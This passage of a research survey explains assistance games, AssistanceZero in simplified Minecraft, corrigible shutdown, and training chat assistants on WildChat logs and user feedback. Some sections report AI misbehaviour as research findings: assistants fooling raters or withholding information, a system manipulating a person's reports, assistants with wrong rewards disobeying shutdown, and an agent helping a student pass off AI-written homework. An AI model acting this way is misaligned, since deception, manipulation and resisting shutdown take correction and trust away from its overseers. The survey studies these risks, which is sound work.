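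Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game, a person can gain by teaching the robot what they value. Suppose a person values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51. They make two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

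The assistant can also increase its reward by learning what the user wants before it acts. In the meeting example, suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to this Thursday and 0.4 to next Thursday. The reward is 1 for a correct booking and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing this Thursday has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the assistant asks first, it learns which Thursday the user means but incurs a penalty of 0.1 for trying the user's patience, so its expected reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

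The assistant could also wait, at a cost of 0.05, and see which week the user opens in the calendar. Suppose users who want this week open this week's page 90% of the time, and users who want next week open it 20% of the time. If this week's page opens, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{this week}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

and booking this Thursday is then worth 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74. If next week's page opens, the belief in next week rises to 0.84, and booking next Thursday is worth 0.68. Averaged over both cases, waiting is worth 0.67 after its cost.

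Asking is therefore best, waiting is second and guessing is far worse, even though the reward contains no bonus for questions. The assistant should book without asking only when it is more than 95% sure of the week. But if the user can fix a wrong booking and the mistake reduces the reward by only 0.2 in total, guessing is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can act optimally using only the current situation and the assistant's belief, but finding an optimal strategy is still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation required by an exponential factor. Even so, experiments before AssistanceZero had fewer than 20 possible goals.

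### Over 10^400 possible houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a simplified Minecraft with 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, including air. That allows more than 10^400 goals. The goals they used were houses that people had designed for an earlier project. The human sees the blueprint as a transparent overlay. The assistant can't see it or exchange messages with the human, so it can learn the goal only by watching the human. Placing or breaking a block earns a reward of 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the building further away.

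Practising with real people would have taken far too long, so the team built eight simulated humans. Two learned by reinforcement learning on the reward and used no recordings. Three were clones trained to imitate recorded play from 18 episodes by five people. In half of those episodes, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The other three combined a clone with planning, using piKL, which searches for moves that earn reward but starts from the clone's probabilities, so it favours moves a person might make.

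| Simulated person | Error in predicting real players' moves | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone of all 18 episodes | 1.89 | 41% |
| The same clone, with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is the cross-entropy on people building alone, and lower is better. The two simulated people trained without recordings were much too efficient. The clone predicted single moves best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors compounded. Adding planning fixed most of the slowness and made the predictions only slightly less accurate. More data reduced the error, which was 2.11 for a clone trained on only the nine solo episodes.

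### The network and the search

AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, chooses moves by tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and tracks how well each one goes. This requires knowing what follows from each move and who wins. In an assistance game, the assistant doesn't know either for certain, because what happens next depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden goal.

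AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that predicts, from the history of play, which of the assistant's actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block type belongs at each position, and what the human will do next. Each simulation in the search has four steps.

1. Pick an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
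2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state and average the reward over the predicted goals. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold wood and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't tried, estimate the reward still to come from there, and credit the total to the actions that led to it.

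The network updates its prediction of the goal after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

In training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each move. Afterwards, the training program adjusts the network so that its favoured actions match the search's choices and its other predictions match what happened. The program has access to the blueprint, so it can correct the network's goal prediction directly. The network's prediction of the human's next move is separate from the simulated human, which chooses that move using the blueprint.

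### Results against the baselines

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without predicting the human's moves. All the assistants in this table worked with a cloned human on houses they had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
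|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO probably failed because its reward was noisy. The reward includes the human's successes and mistakes, which the assistant barely controls, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Also training the PPO network to predict the blueprint didn't fix this, which suggests the assistant has to plan with the prediction, as AssistanceZero does in its search. The finished assistant did just as well without the search, so the search matters mainly during training.

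The best PPO version earned reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

They also trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict, without seeing the blueprint, a cloned human's next move, and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The second started from that model and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The simulated human that combined cloning and planning needed 245 block actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

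Predicting a person's next move is a poor guide to helping, because the most useful action is often to work on another part of the house. The copying assistant also had only nine episodes of help to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps. Both relied on the same small set of recordings, but a simulated partner let AssistanceZero learn much more from them.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. DeepMind's raters had avoided a similar problem in the Playhouse by marking moments within whole episodes, so a comparison might be possible.

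A small study then had sixteen people build the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, well above the copying assistant's 1.7 but below an expert human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections, because it often broke the remaining wrong blocks itself after someone broke one or two.

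### Whether the assistant could still gain by deceiving

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive that RLHF creates. RLHF rewards an assistant that fools its rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so the assistant gets no reward for convincing them that an unfinished house is finished.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give an example that supports this. An assistant tries to install software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user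 runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average value rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on even though this reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding them.

But they also prove that an assistant with exactly the user's goals sometimes does best by withholding information. If it knows which software versions are compatible and can't tell the user, it should hide the incompatible ones from the user's list. It may also benefit from making two similar machines look different, so that the user's choice reveals a preference it can use later.

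A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 or 7 units with equal probability. A full manual shows the exact difference, while a summary shows only which setting is better, so a user who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. Under the Boltzmann model with *c* = 1, the user picks the better setting 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 98% when it is 4 and 99.9% when it is 7. The user therefore gains 3.93 units on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

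Emmons and colleagues call this interference instead of deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Few users would know the policy, so the distinction is not very reassuring when the assistant disguises machines. If both sides can communicate freely, the assistant never needs to hide versions or disguise machines. A chat assistant can usually just tell the user or ask, so it should have less incentive to do either, though reading and answering take time.

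The Minecraft experiment doesn't test the claim about deception. The assistant can't send messages, and the program scores the building against the real blueprint.

### When the assumptions are wrong

An assistance game also needs a model of how people act on their goals, and that model can't be learned from observed behaviour alone. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of their eight simulated people, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two unrealistically efficient simulated people did worst.

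A wrong model of the human can also make manipulation look worthwhile. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), a person wants one of three options and reports it honestly unless the system manipulates them. Manipulation shifts the report in a regular way. A system that expects a particular shift can manipulate the person, correct the report for that shift, and expect a higher reward than the 2/3 it would get by leaving them alone and obeying. If the shift goes the other way, the system gets −2/3, less than the 0 it would get by shutting down.

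The assumed set of goals can also be wrong. If the user wants to cancel the meeting with Dana, an assistant that considers only this week and next week will treat every answer as evidence for one of those weeks. The Minecraft reward counts only blocks, so it cannot represent a player who wants to build the roof themselves because they enjoy it.

This matters most when people try to stop a system. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal gives an assistant a reason to accept correction and shutdown. Suppose a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average, but first letting a well-informed person decide whether to switch the assistant off is worth 0.6. If every goal the assistant considers possible favours the action, though, it gains nothing by letting the person decide. *Incorrigibility in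 the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that assistants with a wrong reward function may disobey a shutdown command, and concludes that uncertainty is no substitute for a working shutdown button.

### Corrigible help in one round

Even when an assistant's set of possible goals includes the right one, it can start out so confident in a wrong one that the person can't correct it in time. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places a third, and then the robot places the last. A compact shape needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

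A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the compact shape would then always start at the side, and someone who wants the tall one would start at the side half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial belief in the compact shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With *b* = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block on the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, the person cannot get the compact shape.

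Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person is teaching and chooses each move with a literal, slightly error-prone robot in mind. Someone who wants the tall shape should then start by placing a block on top, because that gives the literal robot the clearest signal. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the compact shape, whatever it believed before. Reading actions as deliberate signals in this way is called pragmatic, and choosing actions to be read this way is called pedagogic. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The calculation then takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

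This works only if people use the signals. Suppose *b* is accurate, so 20% of people want the compact shape, and nobody is teaching. The literal robot completes the right shape 80% of the time, because it always builds the tall one. The pragmatic robot is right only 60% of the time, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give people more control, which is true for anyone who learns the signals. They tested the method only on this block example, without human participants.

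### Helping without inferring the goal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method that does not need a set of goals. It trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much the person's next action influences what happens later. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the action and the future given the present, *I*(action; future | present). Routine code is so predictable that typing it has little influence in this sense. An assistant that writes the routine part and then stops brings the programmer to the next real decision sooner.

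Training requires only finished text. The method cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to compute the probability of each token that follows. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, about 0.80 in the simulated tests. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, their running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34, so the assistant learns to write the first three and then stop. This is behavioural cloning with a rule for where to stop. Predictability is only a rough guide to importance, since the rule also stops at an arbitrary variable name.

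Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated programmer on 554 competition problems. These are the success rates when Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, played the programmer:

| Assistant model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B parameters | 17.0% | 9.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.3% | 16.7% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 16.1% | 14.5% | 24.9% |

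The paper's headline figure, a 192% rise over a fine-tuned baseline, matches only the first row. Fine-tuning had made that baseline much worse, and the rise over the same model before fine-tuning is 66%. The same model also generated the training programs and simulated the programmer, which probably made the programmer easier to predict.

A study with 18 people is better evidence. Fourteen preferred Empower to an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the accepted text. Empower also made about 38% fewer suggestions, so some of its appeal may have come from interrupting less.

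### What a language assistant would need

For chat, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating messages as actions and written task descriptions as goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Suh and colleagues have already used parts of this setup to train chat assistants. They gave the judge a description of what the user wanted but withheld it from the assistant, which is the basic structure of an assistance game.

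The argument about deception is weaker, however, when a language model judges from a conversation whether the task is done, because the judge can be wrong and an assistant can then earn reward by misleading it. In Minecraft, a program compares every block with the blueprint. Hidden software tests are harder to fool than a language model, but they exist only for some tasks. The simulated user also has to behave like a real one, which is harder to achieve in conversation than in block-building.

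Goals are another obstacle, because AssistanceZero can represent its belief as a probability for each block type at each position, but there is no such grid for what someone wants from an email. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. Their alternative needs no training. A language model writes a few guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort, as in the meeting example.

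In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, this method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When simulated users could correct a bad answer afterwards, the method relied on corrections and asked fewer questions. Ordinary reasoning models mostly asked fewer questions when allowed more reasoning effort. The method looks only one question ahead, and nobody has tried it with real users.

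Other researchers train the assistant to ask clarifying questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with patient and impatient simulated users, so that it learns to use a limited number of questions well.

Computation may be the hardest constraint. AssistanceZero's 8 million training steps, at 100 simulations each, required about 800 million simulations. This was feasible because the simplified Minecraft runs about 100 times as fast as the real game. In a chat, each simulation would need a language model to write at least one message. Faster hardware would not remove every limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly.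 The methods are guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

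## Learning from recorded chats with users

Training on recorded chats doesn't require simulating users, because real people have already written that side of the conversation. The chats also contain information that raters' labels leave out. In the meeting example, a log includes the user's reply to "Which week?" It may also include another user's request, sent twice because the first reply was useless. If the log links conversations by user, it may show that the first user has moved eleven meetings this year and meant the nearest Thursday every time.

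### WildChat

WildChat is the main public source of recorded user chats. The chats come from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The first full release has about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers use WildChat to train assistants directly and to fit user simulators.

The service behind WildChat had no accounts, so researchers have to guess which conversations came from the same user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of chatbots changes over time, links conversations by hashed IP address, country and state, and treats its user-level results with caution. A later, larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its daily traffic has huge spikes that don't look like people chatting, so the paper uses only data from before September 2024.

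Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain depend heavily on the definition. Jin and colleagues, who found feedback in 26.5% of user messages, count any renewed attempt that adds something as feedback. By that definition, 83% of messages after the fifth turn are feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it, which could just as well be an ordinary next question. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction and found them in only 12.8% of multi-turn conversations.

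### Rewriting an answer after a complaint

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, turned these follow-ups into training data for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their first method has four steps.

1. A language model finds follow-ups that ask for the same thing again with some feedback.
2. Llama rewrites the answer that prompted the follow-up, using the feedback. Its instructions are to stay safe whatever the user suggests, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that.
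3. The rewrite and the original become a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer.
4. Llama trains on the pair together with a "persona", a list of up to five points about how this user likes to be answered, which a language model has drawn from the user's past messages.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. If *x* is the conversation before the answer, *p* the persona, *y*⁺ the rewrite, *y*⁻ the original and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, training raises

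$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracketed term is zero and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the bracketed term becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, σ gives 0.8.

In the meeting example, the original is "Which week?" and the rewrite is "Done, it's on this Thursday". Training teaches the model to prefer the second reply given only a request that doesn't specify the week. This could be reasonable if the persona includes the fact that the user always means the nearest Thursday, because the model is then learning to use information about the user. Without that fact, it is learning to guess the week.

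Many requests get no follow-up, so the second method doesn't need one. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. If a user's history shows a taste for statistics, training would push the model towards answers with numbers.

Personas matter because users want different things. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. A single reward model that doesn't take the user into account will tend to favor the majority's choice on each of these preferences.

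Jin and colleagues kept only English conversations of at most ten turns, from users who had between 3 and 100 conversations and gave meaningful feedback. They dropped any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. They also dropped pairs with a short rejected answer, reasoning that vague prompts tend to produce short answers. A clarifying question like "Which week?" is far too short to pass this filter, which probably removed most clarifying questions from the data, good or bad.

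### How much the complaints added

For the main test, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. These are the percentages of comparisons that the new answer won:

| Training | Fits the user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Answers rewritten without seeing the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
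| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

When the model trained on complaints also had access to the user's persona while answering, its score for fitting the user rose to 62.5 and its overall score to 54.9.

The users' words helped, but about 70% of the overall gain from rewriting came without them, from giving the model a second try at the answer and filtering for the better attempts. The persona added more than three points overall and eight points on fitting the user. The eight-point gain is slightly inflated because o3 judged fit against a persona produced with the same prompt as the training personas. Ten people who compared answers preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time, though they were judging on behalf of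 users they had never met.

On standard tests of instruction following, which have no particular user, the extra information made almost no difference. On AlpacaEval, the reward model with personas raised Llama's score from 20.9% to 77.9%, and the one without personas raised it to 77.0%.

Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on feedback from simulated rather than real users. WildChat has few suitable conversations, so Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which paid annotators had marked every step. A simulated user then gave a hint such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Few real users could find the first wrong step so reliably. Jin and colleagues also didn't compare this method with rewriting the solutions without the hint.

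Without the quality filter, the gain from complaint-based rewrites fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the user tests and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard ones. So the method relies on a reward model trained elsewhere to filter out unreliable complaints. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, also built preference pairs from WildChat, but wanted a model that suits most users. In one version of their dataset, the rejected answer is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4 writes the preferred answer after reading a summary of what the user wanted. In the other version, the model being trained writes both answers and sees the summary only when writing the preferred one. The dataset has 20,281 samples.

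Training on Shi and colleagues' data improved three small models considerably. Phi 3 went from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval when trained on the version with GPT-4's answers. But much of this gain came from GPT-4. As a baseline, they took prompts from an older dataset and had GPT-4 write two answers to each and pick the better one, and Phi 3 reached 32.5% after training on the result. Qwen 2 did slightly worse after training on their data with GPT-4's answers than on this baseline (39.4% against 40.6%), so their claim that their data is consistently better is slightly too strong.

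The advantage was clearer on held-out requests from dissatisfied WildChat users. Llama 3 trained on the complaints beat Llama 3 trained on the older prompts in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw what the user had asked for, which suggests that a judge without this information can miss the improvement.

### Training towards the answer in hindsight

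The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which the first section described in outline, needs no pairs, no reward model and no rewritten answers. If *x* is the conversation and *o* is the user's follow-up, shown to the model with a note that it is a future message to be used as a guide, the score for each token *y*ᵢ of the original reply is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

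and the update moves the parameters along

$$\sum_i A_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

with *A*ᵢ held fixed. Tokens that look better in hindsight become more probable, and tokens that look worse become less probable. On average, this is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers to its hindsight answers. Because the model is its own teacher, the technique is called self-distillation.

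Here is the meeting example with invented probabilities, treating each reply as a single unit:

| Reply | Before any follow-up | Shown "This week. Obviously." | Shown "Next week, please." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which week?" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Books this Thursday | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The score for "Which week?" is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30. Nearly all of it comes from the first word, because "week" is about as likely after "Which" in either case. Training therefore makes the model less likely to start a question here.

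The earlier worry about sensible questions applies even when the user welcomes them. In the last column, asking scores −2.30 whether the user is polite and glad to be asked or irritated. Guessing scores higher on average. Suppose 60% of users mean this week. When the guess is right, the user writes "Thanks", and the hindsight probability of booking this Thursday rises slightly, to 0.40, for a score of +0.29. When it's wrong, the user objects, the probability drops to 0.05 and the score is −1.79. The average is 0.6 × 0.29 − 0.4 × 1.79 = −0.54, well above −2.30. In the assistance game, asking was by far the better choice with the same 60% chance.

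Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their score equals the user's hidden reward for the reply, minus a normalising term. An answer to a question fits those assumptions poorly, since it may contain no verdict on the reply. How far a real model would shift depends on how it interprets the follow-up. They suggest that the note could also contain principles for interpreting feedback, and one could be not to count an answered question as a mistake.

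The method handles irrelevant follow-ups well. If a user gets a draft email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the scores are close to zero. If the user instead asks for a more formal version, words like "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores.

They trained on 14,000 conversations, taken either from WildFeedback, which selects for feedback, or at random from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters:

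| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback conversations | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and training on random conversations instead of selected ones reduced or eliminated them but did little damage. Results also varied by model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained eight points on AlpacaEval and lost about one on mathematics and code, while two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models mostly gained a point or less. Training models to imitate the recorded replies was much worse, cutting the smaller Qwen3's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This isn't surprising, since many of the replies came from GPT-3.5 and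 more than half of the conversations include a dissatisfied user.

The training in this experiment only approximated the intended method, because the formula is meant to score a model's own replies and these replies came from other models. The tests that did use the model's own replies (on-policy data) relied on simulated users. After 50 interactions in those tests, the 4-billion-parameter model had learned a user's preferred style well enough to beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new preference.

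### OpenClaw-RL: every reply and tool result

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools. Its system is named after OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. After each action, a judge model uses whatever comes next, such as a user's message, an error or a passing test, to vote on whether the action was good, bad or neutral. This gives a reward for nearly every step. If the next message also explains what should have happened, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint. The system then computes the same kind of log-ratio as above, with the hint in place of the user's raw message.

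These ratios can be extreme, so the system caps them. In one test without the cap, answers kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was used.

The personal agents learned from simulated users working on school mathematics. A model trained on three users at once, with both rewards and hints, needed about 10 sessions to learn to satisfy a user's preferences from the first reply, compared with 14 with rewards alone and 30 with hints alone. But when each user had a separate model, the model needed 15 sessions, the same as two systems that only store notes about the user. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the agent learned to provide it, though neither the reward nor the hint reflected the teacher's interests.

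For agents judged mainly on whether they complete a task, adding step-by-step rewards raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 in a tool-use test, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 in operating a computer's graphical interface. In principle, the same system could keep learning from a product's own users.

### When feedback makes answers worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got much less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat requests and fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users.

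| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions but the worst of the three trained results on complex ones. Mistral's WildBench score dropped by about 20 points. The benefit on short questions appeared for Vicuna but not for Mistral when the chats came from LMSYS, a site people mostly use to compare models.

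Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help only on easier tasks, or may teach a model to look for unspoken wishes when it should follow a detailed request closely. The second explanation seems plausible. If a user asks for a plot and later wants the y-axis labelled, the improved answer has a label that the first message didn't mention. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to add things, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it already says exactly what the user wants.

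The results conflict less with those of Jin and colleagues than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues cloned the improved answers without a quality filter. Jin and colleagues also found that cloning did worse than preference training, and that unfiltered feedback added only about three points.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) also dispute the judges in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the feedback works but the evaluations miss its benefit. They planted errors in good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it erases every user, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. With feedback explaining the fix, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 96% of the errors, compared with 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 78% with feedback and 43% without. On real complaints, Gemini's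 rate was 89% with feedback and 70% without, while Qwen's was 53% with feedback and 26% without.

In the real cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred that answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers, and 54% when Qwen had. Judges seem to have trouble detecting errors that similar models can't find on their own, and to reward polish instead.

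This is good evidence against trusting a judge that hasn't seen the complaint, and it may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found when a reward model compared individual answers. It is weaker evidence about their WildBench scores, which come from new requests with no complaint to address. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold for training but haven't tested that. Their figures for real complaints are also uncertain, because the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

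They also found that only 48% of real complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is useful for learning that user's preferences but misleading about everyone else's. Training one model for all users on such complaints could make it worse, even if every user was right.

### Who complains, and what silence means

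The people in these logs aren't typical users. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and others in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations. Only some of them leave feedback, which narrows the sample further. WildFeedback found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

Learning from praise may also be unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the examples, they saw users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to be safe when generating preferred answers, but they admit this isn't foolproof. Users could also leave misleading feedback on purpose, and self-distillation alone can't distinguish this from an honest complaint.

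Most users neither praise nor complain, and their silence is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues attribute the rarity of praise to satisfied users leaving without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that dissatisfied users do the same. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations and counted 62,557 failures. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and many simply left.

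By these figures, about 57% of the conversations without a visible failure had still failed (49,368 out of 86,811). A reward that treated all of these conversations as successes would be wrong more often than right. The count depends on how a language model labeled failures, and although a second model mostly agreed with the labels, both could be wrong in the same way. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations were a single exchange, so they had no later message in which the user could complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

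Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the requests. The models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. These were also single exchanges, with no real user to react to the new answers, so the experiment can't show whether people now complain more.

Learning from follow-ups therefore misses most failures, including those the user never noticed. Of the methods here, only the persona-based reward model learns from requests the user didn't follow up on, by predicting what the user would have liked.

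### Consent

WildChat has clearer consent from its users than most logs do, but some privacy and consent problems remain. Some users typed in personal details, and language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data. Users who agreed to release their conversations did not necessarily agree to have a model compile a profile from months of them, as the persona methods do. Other people also appear in the logs without having been asked, as Dana would in the meeting example.

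Liu and colleagues mention the privacy risk and ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance, without saying what these would involve. Companies hold far larger logs, which they often can't publish. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, for example, analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that its authors can't release, and repeats the analysis on WildChat so others can check it.

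## Training assistants against simulated users

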